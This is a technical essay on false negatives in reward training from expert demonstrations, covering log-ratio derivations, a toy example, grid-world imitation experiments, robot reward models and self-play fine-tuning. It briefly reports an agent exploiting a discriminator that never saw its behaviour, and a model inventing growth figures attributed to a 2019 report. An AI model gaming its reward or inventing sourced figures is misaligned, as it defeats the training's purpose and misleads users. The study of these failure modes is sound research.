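# False negatives in reward training when model samples are as good as the expert demonstrations

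## How a reward is learned from demonstrations, and where false negatives come from

In reward training, a stage of language model fine-tuning, a developer fits a reward model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt, then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is usually trained on preference labels, which people produce by reading two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. These labels are expensive, and for many tasks nobody has collected them. Demonstrations, which are responses written by an expert, are often easier to find. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) mentions highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, and *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) mentions medical diagnoses and the conversations of customer-support staff. The "expert" can also be a stronger language model.

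A demonstration on its own contains no comparison, so the developer compares it with a sample, which is a response to the same prompt generated by the model under training or an earlier version of it. Training then raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the sample. The model that generates the samples is called the generator, or policy. Methods of this kind can be called demonstration-contrast training, whether the reward is a separate network or is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

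Nobody has to look at the responses to label them. The demonstration always counts as preferred and the model's response as non-preferred, a rule that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in their tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They call the rule reasonable on the assumption that the expert data are of high quality. That assumption seems too weak, because the rule needs the demonstrations to be better than the model's responses, and the responses can be just as good even when the expert data are excellent.

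A false negative is a sample that is labeled negative although it is at least as good as the demonstration. In classification, the term usually means a positive case that the classifier missed, but here the error is in the training label. The good share, α, is the fraction of samples that are at least as good as the demonstrations. With a weak generator, α is close to zero and the labeling rule is nearly always right. As the generator improves, α rises but the rule stays the same, so more of the negative labels are wrong.

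### Two losses with one optimum

Fix a prompt. Let p_demo(y) be the probability that the expert answers with response y, and p_sample(y) the probability that the generator does. The simplest way to train a reward r is to train a classifier, or discriminator, that tells the two sources apart. Its output is D(y) = σ(r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, and training maximises

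E_demo[log D(y)] + E_sample[log(1 − D(y))].

A given response y contributes p_demo(y) log D + p_sample(y) log(1 − D) to this sum. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D(y) = p_demo(y) / (p_demo(y) + p_sample(y)).

The reward is the quantity inside the sigmoid, which is log D − log(1 − D). Sun and van der Schaar use exactly this as their reward. Substituting the optimal D, the sum in the denominator cancels and leaves

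r(y) = log [p_demo(y) / p_sample(y)].

This result assumes equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) states. Other proportions add the same constant to every reward, so the order of the rewards doesn't change.

The other common loss works on pairs. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which response a beats response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with y a demonstration and y′ a sample. To find the optimum, take any two responses a and b. The pair turns up with a as the demonstration at a rate of p_demo(a) p_sample(b), and the other way round at a rate of p_demo(b) p_sample(a). The loss is lowest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals the fraction of cases in which a is the demonstration. Taking the log of the odds,

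r(a) − r(b) = log [p_demo(a) / p_sample(a)] − log [p_demo(b) / p_sample(b)].

The pairwise reward is therefore the same log ratio, up to a constant that can differ between prompts. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove a general version of this result for one or more negatives per positive. Their negatives come from a fixed noise distribution, but the argument also holds for each prompt when the noise is the generator's own output. They also find that the ranking loss recovers the right distribution even when the normalising constant varies with the prompt, while the classifier loss needs a score function flexible enough to absorb that constant. This is a reason to prefer pairs, but it doesn't affect false negatives, because the constant is the same for every response to a prompt.

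The logistic shape of the loss does not matter much either. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* shows that any increasing function of the probability that an item is positive is an optimal score for ranking positives above negatives. Here, that probability is the optimal D above, which increases with the density ratio.

The log ratio measures how much more often the expert writes a response than the generator does, so it is low for responses that the generator writes more often. Quality is not a term in the derivation, and the log ratio tracks it to the extent that the expert and the generator differ in quality and in little else.

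Ordinary preference data avoid this problem because both responses usually come from the same model, and a person picks one. Each response is equally likely to appear on either side of the comparison, so the source probabilities cancel and the label depends only on the person's choice. Zeng and colleagues' tutorial motivates the Bradley-Terry formula with a judge who perceives each response's reward plus random noise, and so sometimes errs when two responses are close in reward. Demonstration-contrast training has no judge, so every good sample gets a wrong label.

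### Three types of response

A small example shows how the reward changes as the generator improves. Suppose every response to a prompt is one of three types: good in the expert's style, good in the model's style, or bad in the model's style. The two good types are equally good. The figures are invented, and the rewards are the log ratios that either loss would reach with unlimited data.

| Type of response | Demonstrations | Weak generator | Strong generator | Reward against weak | Reward against strong |
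|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, expert style | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.75 | 2.14 |
| Good, model style | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 | −1.61 |
| Bad, model style | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −2.89 | −2.08 |

The good share α is 0.10 for the weak generator and 0.60 for the strong one. The reward gap between good and bad responses in the model's style falls from 3.11 against the weak generator to 0.47 against the strong one. The gap between good responses in the two styles, which should be zero, rises slightly from 3.53 to 3.75. Against the strong generator, the reward therefore depends mostly on style and only slightly on quality.

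The reason is that most of the gap of 3.11, which looked like knowledge of quality, came from the weak generator's failures. The demonstrations contain good model-style responses twice as often as bad ones, which contributes log 2, or 0.69. The other 2.42 comes from the weak generator, which writes bad responses in its own style about eleven times as often as good ones. The strong generator succeeds more often than it fails, so it contributes −0.22, and the gap is 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47.

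With the strong generator, 43.5% of training pairs compare a good expert-style response with a good model-style one, and 98% of those favour the expert's style. Only 6.5% of pairs compare a good model-style response with a bad one, and in 38% of those the bad response is the demonstration, so it is wrongly labelled as better. With the weak generator, that error rate is about 4%. A reward model trained on a finite number of the strong generator's pairs therefore gets a weak, noisy signal about quality and a strong, clean one about style.

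The problem gets worse as the generator improves further. If its proportions moved to 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, the gap would be −0.56, and bad responses in the model's style would receive a higher reward than good ones.

### What false negatives do to the reward

The harm from a false negative depends on how it differs from the demonstrations. The mildest case is a generator whose good responses are distributed exactly like the expert's. Style then no longer matters, leaving one good type, which makes up 95% of the demonstrations, and one bad type. The reward gap between them is log 19 + log((1 − α)/α). It is 5.14 when α is 0.10, 2.54 when α is 0.60, and zero when α is 0.95, where the generator is as reliable as the expert. Below that value, false negatives shrink the gap, but good responses still rank above bad ones because the same kind of good response also appears among the positives, which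 raises its reward.

That rescue fails when the good samples are in a style that is rare in the demonstrations. The reward then scores them almost as low as bad ones, as in the table. Any source cue, meaning a feature that reveals who wrote a response but not how good it is, can have the same effect. Typical source cues are length, layout and favourite phrases. Sun and van der Schaar point out that, in text, the demonstrator and the model under training are different writers, so verb choice or response format can dominate what the reward model learns. They expect the problem to be worse when the negatives come from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, because its responses are closer to the demonstrations in quality and source cues make up most of the remaining difference.

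When the samples are better than the demonstrations, the learned reward ranks wrong answers above right ones, even if the two sources don't differ in style. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the generator 95% of the time, a right answer gets a reward of log(0.90/0.95) = −0.05. A wrong answer gets log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69, because wrong answers are twice as common in the demonstrations as in the samples.

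Sun and van der Schaar report a case in which a model trained on an expert's demonstrations outscored the expert. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, on demonstrations from GPT-4 for a task on harmless replies. Publicly available reward models scored the fine-tuned GPT-2 higher than GPT-4. The example is somewhat weakened because GPT-4's interface filtered some of the harmful test queries and gave no proper answer to them, which presumably lowered its score. Still, real demonstration sets do contain refusals and lapses, and the loss treats them as positives like every other demonstration.

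### What a finite set of demonstrations adds

All the rewards so far assume a classifier trained on the true distributions. In practice, it is trained repeatedly on a fixed set of demonstrations, often one per prompt, while the generator can produce unlimited new samples.

Even in the three-type example, there is a 12% chance that twenty demonstrations include no good response in the model's style, although the expert writes such responses one time in ten. The estimated ratio for that type is then zero, and its reward has no lower limit. The problem is worse with real responses, because hardly any long text occurs twice. On the training data, the density ratio is therefore unbounded at every demonstration and zero at every other response. A sufficiently flexible classifier can approach that solution by memorising accidental details of the demonstrations, such as a name, a typing error or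 an odd choice of example, which even good samples lack. It can therefore separate the two sources perfectly on its training set even when the expert and the generator have the same distribution, and it will then assign large reward gaps where the true gap is zero.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the difference between its ideal training objective and the version computed from n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most (C_r − C_p) √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), where C_r is an upper limit on the reward and C_p is a lower limit on the log-probability that a reference model gives to any response. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It has no term for the flexibility of the reward model, so it seems best read as applying to one fixed reward. The difference can be larger for a reward that training has selected because it fits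 those same demonstrations. The bound is also loose for long responses, because C_p is then a large negative number.

### The case for lowering samples anyway

There is a good argument that nothing in this account is an error. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from observed behaviour. In the maximum-likelihood version, as Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, set it out for language models, one looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. "Best" includes a penalty of weight β on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model p_ref. The best policy for a reward r is then

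π(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-probability of a demonstration is log p_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Differentiating with respect to the parameters of the reward, the first term disappears, and the derivative of log Z turns out to be the average of ∇r over the policy's own responses, divided by β. Hence the gradient of the likelihood is

(1/β) × (E_demo[∇r(y)] − E_π[∇r(y)]).

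Cai and colleagues derive the same expression and label its halves "expert answers" and "policy answers". The minus sign comes from Z, not from an assumption that samples are bad. Probabilities must sum to one, so making the demonstrations more likely makes other responses less likely.

If the strong generator is the policy and each response type has one free reward parameter, the gradient is proportional to 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 for good expert-style responses, 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 for good model-style ones and 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35 for bad ones. Good model-style responses therefore get the largest reward cut. This is correct under maximum likelihood, because the model writes them five times as often as the expert does. The cut ends once the policy's distribution equals the expert's, because the two halves of the gradient then cancel on average. By then 95% of the policy's responses are good,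 up from 60% at the start.

The pairwise loss can also be derived from imitation learning. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy of the form given above, with β set to 1, and fits it to the distribution of chosen responses. It then replaces the reference distribution in Z with one that puts half its weight on the chosen response and half on the rejected one, which gives exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. The replacement is crude, but on this view fitting a reward to pairs is a way of imitating the chosen responses. When those are expert demonstrations, the purpose is to imitate the expert.

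There is some evidence that matching can also deliver quality. Li and colleagues trained models of about one billion parameters on only the preferred responses from a human preference dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs. Plain supervised fine-tuning gave the non-preferred response the higher probability, while their two methods, which contrast demonstrations with the model's own output, favoured the preferred one. One of these methods includes self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) as a special case. But models of that size are likely to be closer to the weak generator in the table than to the strong one, and for the weak generator the log ratio carries a lot of information about quality.

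Whether a false negative is an error depends on the goal. If the goal is to reproduce the expert, a negative label is correct however good the sample is, because the label records only the sample's source. The label is wrong if the goal is quality. Published work tends to state the goal of reproducing the expert but measure quality. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues define the best reward as the one whose policy best fits the demonstrations, then test that reward on how often it agrees with human preferences. A reward that gives good responses low scores for being in the wrong style fails that test, even if it has solved its training problem.

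The two goals diverge most plainly when the generator is better than the expert. In the example with right and wrong answers, perfect matching takes the model from 95% right to 90%. The goals also diverge when the policy cannot fully match the expert. The improvement from 60% to 95% good relied on the model adopting the expert's style. If it cannot, or if the developer uses the reward only to pick the best of several samples from a fixed model, most choices are between responses in the model's own style, and the gap that matters is the 0.47. Grid-world experiments that remove successful samples from the negatives directly test how much harm the wrong labels do.

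Cancellation also holds only on average, over many pairs. When the two distributions are equal, a single pair still raises the reward for one response and lowers it for the other. Cai and colleagues report that as the policy approaches the expert, a classifier that judges one answer at a time declines towards random guessing. The policy's updates then become noisy and uninformative, which makes training unstable. So a policy that has matched its expert keeps receiving updates that are mostly noise, even though it is at an optimum in theory.

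## Grid-world instruction following: what happens when successful samples are removed from the negatives

Measuring the harm from false negatives requires knowing which samples are good. In most language tasks a human has to judge this, but in a simulated world a program can check whether an agent carried out its instruction. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) used such a world for what is probably the cleanest causal test of the problem. In adversarial imitation learning, the developer alternates between training a discriminator to tell an expert's episodes (attempts at a task) from an agent's and training the agent to raise the score the discriminator gives its episodes. This is demonstration-contrast training with the agent as the generator and its episodes as the samples, using movements instead of text.

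### The tasks and the discriminator

The experiments use the two-dimensional grid world from *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018). The agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and receives an instruction in a small subset of English. A verifier checks whether the agent's actions fulfil the instruction. A hand-written bot, built with knowledge of the tasks, supplies successful demonstrations.

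The main results cover three tasks, each set in a single room. In GoToLocal, the agent must go to an object of a given type and colour. In PickupLoc, it must pick up an object, and the instructions also describe objects by where they lie relative to the agent's starting position, as in "pick up a box in front of you". In PutNextLocal, it must put one object next to another. The bot's demonstrations are short, averaging about five, six and twelve steps respectively.

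The discriminator takes the instruction c and the whole episode τ as input. It needs a memory because the last view doesn't always show whether the agent succeeded. For example, putting a ball next to a key can produce the same final view as putting the key next to the ball, but only one of these fulfils the instruction. The training loss is the classifier loss given earlier, and the agent gets a single reward of −log(1 − D(c, τ)) at the end of the episode. With the optimal D, this reward equals log(1 + p_demo/p_sample), so it ranks episodes in the same order as the log ratio.

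### Oracle filtering

The baseline treats every agent episode as a negative. Oracle filtering differs only in using the true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and remove them from the negatives. The agent never receives the true reward.

In theory, this filtering turns the discriminator into a success detector. The negatives no longer include any successful episodes, so the optimal D is 1 for every success the bot might produce, even if the agent produces it far more often. The bot never fails, so the optimal D is 0 for the agent's failures.

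Żołna and colleagues first measured how many demonstrations behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to copy the expert's actions, needs to exceed 99% success. It needed between 125,000 and 354,000, depending on the task. They then trained each method on that full set, on an eighth of it and on a sixty-fourth, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent. Its last two columns are for methods that use wrong instructions, which are explained below.

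| Task | Share of demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | All agent episodes negative | Oracle filtering | Wrong instructions | Wrong instructions and done detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| GoToLocal | 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| GoToLocal | 1 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
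| PickupLoc | 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| PickupLoc | 1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal | 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 91.4 | 98.2 |
| PutNextLocal | 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| PutNextLocal | 1 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 99.3 |

With the smallest set of demonstrations, removing the false negatives raises the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% on GoToLocal, from 60.4% to 98.2% on PickupLoc and from 26.9% to 66.7% on PutNextLocal. When they are left in, adversarial training does worse than behavioural cloning on the first two tasks and about the same on the third, so the false negatives cancel the whole benefit of letting the agent practise.

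The gain shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. On GoToLocal, it is 47.2 percentage points with 1/64 of the demonstrations, 12.9 with 1/8 and 1.0 with all of them. The other two tasks follow the same pattern. This fits the earlier explanation, since a discriminator can memorise a small set of demonstrations.

A discriminator did this in an earlier experiment with simulated robot arms. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained agents from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. In a block-lifting task with two irrelevant extra blocks, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in each demonstration. Its output approached 1 on those demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on 25 held-out demonstrations, so it classed new expert behaviour as the agent's.

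The variance between seeds was almost always below 0.2% on solved tasks, but the paper gives no such figure for unsolved ones, which include PutNextLocal under oracle filtering. Training also stopped after 48 hours, so a low score may partly reflect slow learning. Żołna and colleagues write that oracle filtering solves every level with an eighth of the demonstrations, but in their results it scored 93.1% on PutNextLocal with that many and 97.4% with the full set. These limits don't threaten the main finding, since gains of around 40 points on three tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

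The effect also doesn't depend on having many different instructions. When the only instruction was to go to a red ball, oracle filtering raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations.

### Negatives made with a wrong instruction

Oracle filtering needs the true reward, and a developer who had that could train the agent on it directly. Żołna and colleagues therefore use oracle filtering only for diagnosis and propose fake conditioning, a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. It replaces an episode's instruction with a different one drawn at random. If the agent walks to the yellow key, the episode is a success for "go to the yellow key" but a failure for "go to the red ball", so the episode paired with its new instruction is almost certainly a true negative, however good the agent is. The policy still acts on the original instructions.

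The trick can be applied to the agent's episodes or the expert's, and the table shows the agent version. Its weakness is that the discriminator is never trained on an agent episode with its original instruction. The discriminator may also identify some fake pairs without using the agent's behaviour, for example when the instruction names an object that isn't in the room. A second discriminator, the done detector, is meant to fix this. Its positives are complete demonstrations and its negatives are the same demonstrations cut off before the end, all with their original instructions. Positives and negatives both come from the expert, so the done detector cannot tell them apart by their source. The agent's reward is the average of the rewards from the two discriminators.

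With 1/64 of the demonstrations, the combination reaches 98.2% on PutNextLocal, compared with 91.4% for fake conditioning alone and 66.7% for oracle filtering. Removing every false negative is therefore not enough to produce a good reward, and the choice of the remaining negatives matters a great deal.

Filtering may do much worse than fake conditioning applied to the agent's episodes because the two methods supply different kinds of failure, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. A weak agent's failures are often recognisable without the instruction, for instance because it never put anything down. A successful episode with the wrong instruction looks right in every other respect, so the discriminator has to use the instruction to reject it. Such episodes also become more common as the agent improves, while real failures become rarer. Filtering also leaves the source cue in place,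 since all positives still come from the bot and all negatives from the agent, so any habit of the agent's still predicts the label. This cannot be the main reason for the difference, because it is also true of fake conditioning applied to the agent's episodes.

The paper also tests the effect of putting false negatives back. An additional discriminator compared agent episodes with demonstrations without receiving any instruction, so it treated the agent's successes as negatives. Adding its reward to the fake-conditioning reward lowered success with the smallest set of demonstrations from 90.3% to 64.2% on GoToLocal and from 91.4% to 59.4% on PutNextLocal. With larger sets the drop was negligible, which again suggests that false negatives harm training mainly when demonstrations are scarce.

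Żołna and colleagues also trained the discriminator without any agent episodes, applying fake conditioning only to the expert's episodes and leaving out the done detector. With the full set of demonstrations, success on PutNextLocal was 53.1%, well below the unfiltered baseline's 94.9%. They suspect that the agent exploited a discriminator that had never seen its behaviour. So the agent's own episodes are useful as negatives, even though some are mislabelled, because they protect against such exploits.

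The remedy also depends on the agent ending each episode itself, using a "done" action that the experimenters added to the end of every demonstration. Without this action, and with an eighth of the demonstrations, the full method fell from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal.

### Filtering by the discriminator's own score

Two years earlier, *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) had described false negatives under that name and tried to remove them without using the true reward. Its method, AGILE, trains an agent to rearrange coloured blocks on a 5 × 5 grid. The positives are pictures of finished arrangements paired with instructions, and the negatives are states the agent has visited. Before each discriminator update, AGILE ranks a batch of these states by the discriminator's current output,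 drops the highest-scoring ones as probable false negatives and trains on the remaining fraction ρ.

The best setting was ρ = 25%, which discards three-quarters of the states and gave a success rate of 99.5%. Larger values of ρ made training faster at first, but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding so many states is reasonable because a successful agent spends most of its time in goal states. An episode lasts 30 steps and the agent earns reward for every step in a goal state, so an agent that reaches the goal in seven or eight steps and stays there spends about three-quarters of the episode in goal states. The right ρ is then roughly 1 − α, where α is the share of visited states that are goal states. But α changes during training while ρ is fixed, and Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task and warn that too small a value discards the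 most informative negatives.

They also compared the discriminator's decisions with the true reward. It rarely withheld reward from goal states, and these errors stayed below 3%. When ρ was too large, it more often rewarded states that were not goals. This seems surprising, because labelling goal states as negatives pushes their scores down, which should cause it to withhold reward instead. Perhaps the mislabelled goal states made success a poor predictor of the label, so the discriminator relied more on other features, which some failures also had.

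The filter works only while the discriminator ranks good samples above bad ones. It does so for the strong generator in the three-type example, so dropping the top 60% of that generator's samples, which is its good share, removes exactly the false negatives. Once the generator has moved to the proportions 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, the reward ranks bad responses above good responses in the model's style. If filtering starts only then, dropping the top 80% removes all the bad responses and leaves only good responses in the model's style as negatives. Filtering from the start should make this less likely, because the discriminator then never trains on most of the false negatives.

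In the robot-arm study, Żołna and colleagues used a related heuristic. They ended each agent episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps, so that successful behaviour rarely entered the negatives. The heuristic reached human-level performance on three tasks but was not enough by itself on harder ones. Ending episodes based on the true task reward worked clearly better, consistent with the oracle results in the grid world.

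### What carries over to text

These methods work more easily in the grid world than in many text tasks because success in the grid world is binary and a program can check it. Some text tasks share this property. For example, a developer can run a spreadsheet formula to see whether it gives the right result. But the quality of an explanation or a letter varies by degrees, so someone has to decide how bad a sample must be before it counts as a safe negative. That decision requires a way to judge quality, which is what reward training is meant to produce.

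Source cues are also likely to be stronger in text. In the three-type example, a perfect filter leaves only bad responses in the model's style among the negatives. If a small set of demonstrations includes no good response in that style, the discriminator cannot separate the effect of style from that of quality. Oracle filtering could therefore help less in text than its 47-point gain on GoToLocal suggests.

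Fake conditioning has a more basic problem with text. For a prompt x, let q(y) be the probability that the generator gives response y, averaged over all other prompts. The optimal reward is log [p_demo(y | x) / q(y)]. In the grid world, the typical failure for one instruction is a success for another, so q is high for walking to the wrong object and the reward for doing so is low. This is rarely true of text, because a flawed proof of one theorem is not the correct answer to some other prompt. So q is close to zero for both good and bad answers, and the discriminator can get nearly every label right by checking whether the response's topic matches the prompt.

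In theory, the reward could still provide a useful signal even here. In the three-type example, if q is equal for good and bad responses in the model's style, the reward gap between them is log 2 = 0.69, larger than the 0.47 from ordinary negatives. But a discriminator that already separates the training pairs by topic has almost no loss left to reduce, so in practice it would hardly learn to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

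Harder mismatches should help. For example, one-sentence summaries could serve as negatives for a prompt that asks for three sentences, although they would teach the discriminator about length limits and not about whether the summary is accurate. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robot policies that take language instructions, using wrong instructions that are neither too similar to the original nor too different from it. When it replaces both the instruction and the action, the new pair may happen to be correct, so it treats the pair as unlabelled, using the positive-unlabelled learning discussed in a later section.

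On a simulated benchmark that alters familiar tasks, their method beat the strongest earlier policy in all four suites when the task changed, by 46% to 17% in one of them. It was slightly worse in all four when the appearance of objects changed. These numbers don't isolate the effect of the wrong instructions, because the reward also includes an ordinary discriminator that treats all the policy's actions as negatives.

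### Manufactured failures and real ones

Robotics researchers have since used both grid-world techniques on a large scale. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) start from robot video collections that consist mostly of successes. They pair the videos with wrong or nearly right instructions and clip successful episodes to create partial ones, which produced 54,135 additional examples. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, their eight-billion-parameter reward model led to higher success than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model from Google, but fell short of rewards given by people.

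*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that each manufactured negative teaches only the distinction used to make it. A clipped video teaches that an unfinished task earns partial credit. A video played backwards teaches that reversed motion is bad, but when a robot drops an object, the motion runs forwards. Negatives made by perturbing a successful episode may contain traces of the perturbation. The reward model can learn to detect these traces, which are again source cues, except that the source is now the procedure that made the failure.

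Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue on these grounds that robot reward models need data from real failures. They tested three reward models on videos that human evaluators had scored, and measured how often each model ranked a pair of attempts in the same order as the evaluators. Guessing would be right half the time. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one example, a robot told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave it a high reward.

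This supports the claim that current reward models give too much reward, but it is weaker evidence against manufactured negatives. Only one of the three models, ReWind, was trained on negatives made by altering successful episodes. Another was GPT-5 with a prompt and no reward training, and its accuracy also fell on the harder tasks, so something besides the choice of negatives must be contributing.

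In a second, more direct experiment, Tian and colleagues added examples of bad behaviour to the GPT-5 prompt. Written descriptions of failures made little difference, while videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the videos included a reward for each moment. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so part of the gain may be specific to those tasks. Tian and colleagues also did not compare real failures with an equal number of manufactured ones, which a test of the paper's main claim would need. They regard synthetic failures as a complement to real ones.

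The grid-world results are consistent with that more moderate position. Wrong instructions and clipped demonstrations worked better as negatives than real failures on PutNextLocal, where they covered nearly every way of failing. They could not have taught the discriminator about a spilled drink or a damaged object, because no successful episode contains one under any instruction. Text has many failures like these, such as an invented citation or a subtle error in a proof. The model's own samples are the natural place to find them, but someone still has to separate them from the good samples. In the robot data, human evaluators did this by scoring every attempt, which is the kind of labelling that demonstration-contrast training is meant to avoid.

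## Self-play fine-tuning: what the loss does when a sample equals the demonstration

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies demonstration-contrast training to text without a separate reward model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) starts with a model already trained on the demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning, and describes further training as a game between two versions of that model. The older version generates responses, and the newer one learns to distinguish them from the demonstrations.

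### One iteration of SPIN

The current model, p_t, generates a sample y′ for every prompt in the demonstration set. Each sample is paired with the demonstration y for the same prompt, and the demonstration always counts as preferred. Training then adjusts a copy of the model, p, to widen the reward gap between y and y′. The adjusted copy becomes p_(t+1) and generates the samples for the next iteration.

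The reward of a response depends on how much more probable it is under the new model than under the old one:

r(y) = λ log [p(y) / p_t(y)].

The first section gives an expression for the best policy under a Kullback-Leibler penalty. Solving it for r, with p_t as the reference model and λ as the penalty's weight, gives the formula above plus a constant that cancels within each pair. Training the reward therefore also trains the model.

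With Δ = r(y) − r(y′), the loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−Δ)). This is the pairwise loss from the first section, so its optimum is again the log density ratio. The gradient of the loss is

−λ E[σ(−Δ) (∇log p(y) − ∇log p(y′))].

A training step moves against this gradient, so it makes the demonstration more probable and the sample less probable. At the start of an iteration, p equals p_t, so every reward is zero and σ(−Δ) is ½ for every pair. A good sample therefore starts with the same weight as a poor one. As training continues, the weight falls fastest on the pairs that the model separates most easily. The pairs that are hardest to separate keep more of their weight, and these probably include many of the good samples.

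### Identical and reworded answers

If the sample repeats the demonstration word for word, then r(y) = r(y′) for every setting of the parameters, so Δ is zero and the loss is log 2 (about 0.693). The two halves of the gradient cancel, so the pair contributes nothing to the update. It counts as a false negative, but it only wastes computation.

Suppose the demonstration is "The train leaves at noon" and the sample is "The train departs at 12". The model gives "The train" the same probability in both, so those words cancel. Training then raises the probability of "leaves" and lowers that of "departs", although both sentences are correct. With λ = 0.1, halving the loss on this pair requires Δ = 8.8, which means multiplying the odds of the first wording against the second by e^8.8, or about 6,700. With λ = 5, a factor of 1.19 is enough. Training on many pairs at a low learning rate may never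 produce a 6,700-fold shift, but the loss keeps falling as the model moves in that direction.

Exact copies are rare among long answers, so nearly all their false negatives are of this harmful kind.

### Success or instability?

Chen and colleagues regard a model that matches the demonstrations as a success. They prove that when p_t equals the demonstration distribution, p_t minimises the loss. The two responses in a pair then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. Because the loss is convex, its average at any gap Δ and its negative −Δ is at least log 2, and leaving the model unchanged achieves exactly log 2. They acknowledge that a fixed set of human demonstrations limits the model's performance. The demonstrations in their experiments came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the limit there was set by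 those models rather than by humans.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) see the same limit as a defect. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, they argue that if y′ = y, the loss is constant and any model minimises it, which makes training unstable. The paper that introduced SPACE, a method described below, makes the same argument.

The argument holds for one identical pair but not for matching distributions. Suppose the expert and the model each use two wordings equally often. Half the pairs are identical and have a constant loss. The other half contain both wordings, and either is equally likely to be the demonstration. If the model moves to a score gap of 2 between the wordings, the loss on those pairs is 0.127 in one order and 2.127 in the other, so the average rises from 0.693 to 1.127. The loss therefore increases when the model leaves the equilibrium. It is constant everywhere only if each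 prompt has a single possible answer.

The finite set of demonstrations seems a better explanation for instability. With one demonstration and one sample per prompt, the data doesn't include the same two responses with their roles swapped. Such a pair would stop the model from favouring the wording that happened to be the demonstration.

A small λ may also contribute. Chen and colleagues prove that if every iteration reaches the minimum of its loss, p_(t+1) is proportional to p_t (p_demo/p_t)^(1/λ). For any two responses, each iteration then multiplies the difference between the model's log-odds and the expert's by 1 − 1/λ, so the difference shrinks only if λ is above 0.5. With λ = 0.1 the multiplier is −9, and the model would overshoot the expert by more each iteration. Real training stops far short of the minimum, which presumably prevents swings that large. Chen and colleagues used 0.1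 until their last iteration, then raised λ to 5, which gives a multiplier of 0.8. They recommend a larger λ near convergence for stability.

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Ultrachat200k, a 200,000-dialogue subset of UltraChat. They drew 50,000 prompts from that subset and, from the second iteration, also reused the previous iteration's samples. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over iterations 0 to 3, while another epoch of supervised fine-tuning lowered the starting model's score to 57.23. They take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations, and the last gain, 0.19 points, also came after the rise in λ, so the smaller steps may explain part of the slowdown.

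One example in the self-play fine-tuning paper suggests that the model partly learned a cue that marks a response as a demonstration. The question is about economic growth in the English town of Horsham. The demonstration disclaims access to current data and gives no figures. At iteration 2, the model's answer opens with a similar disclaimer but then gives growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8%, attributed to a 2019 report.

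### T-SPIN: a third response as an anchor

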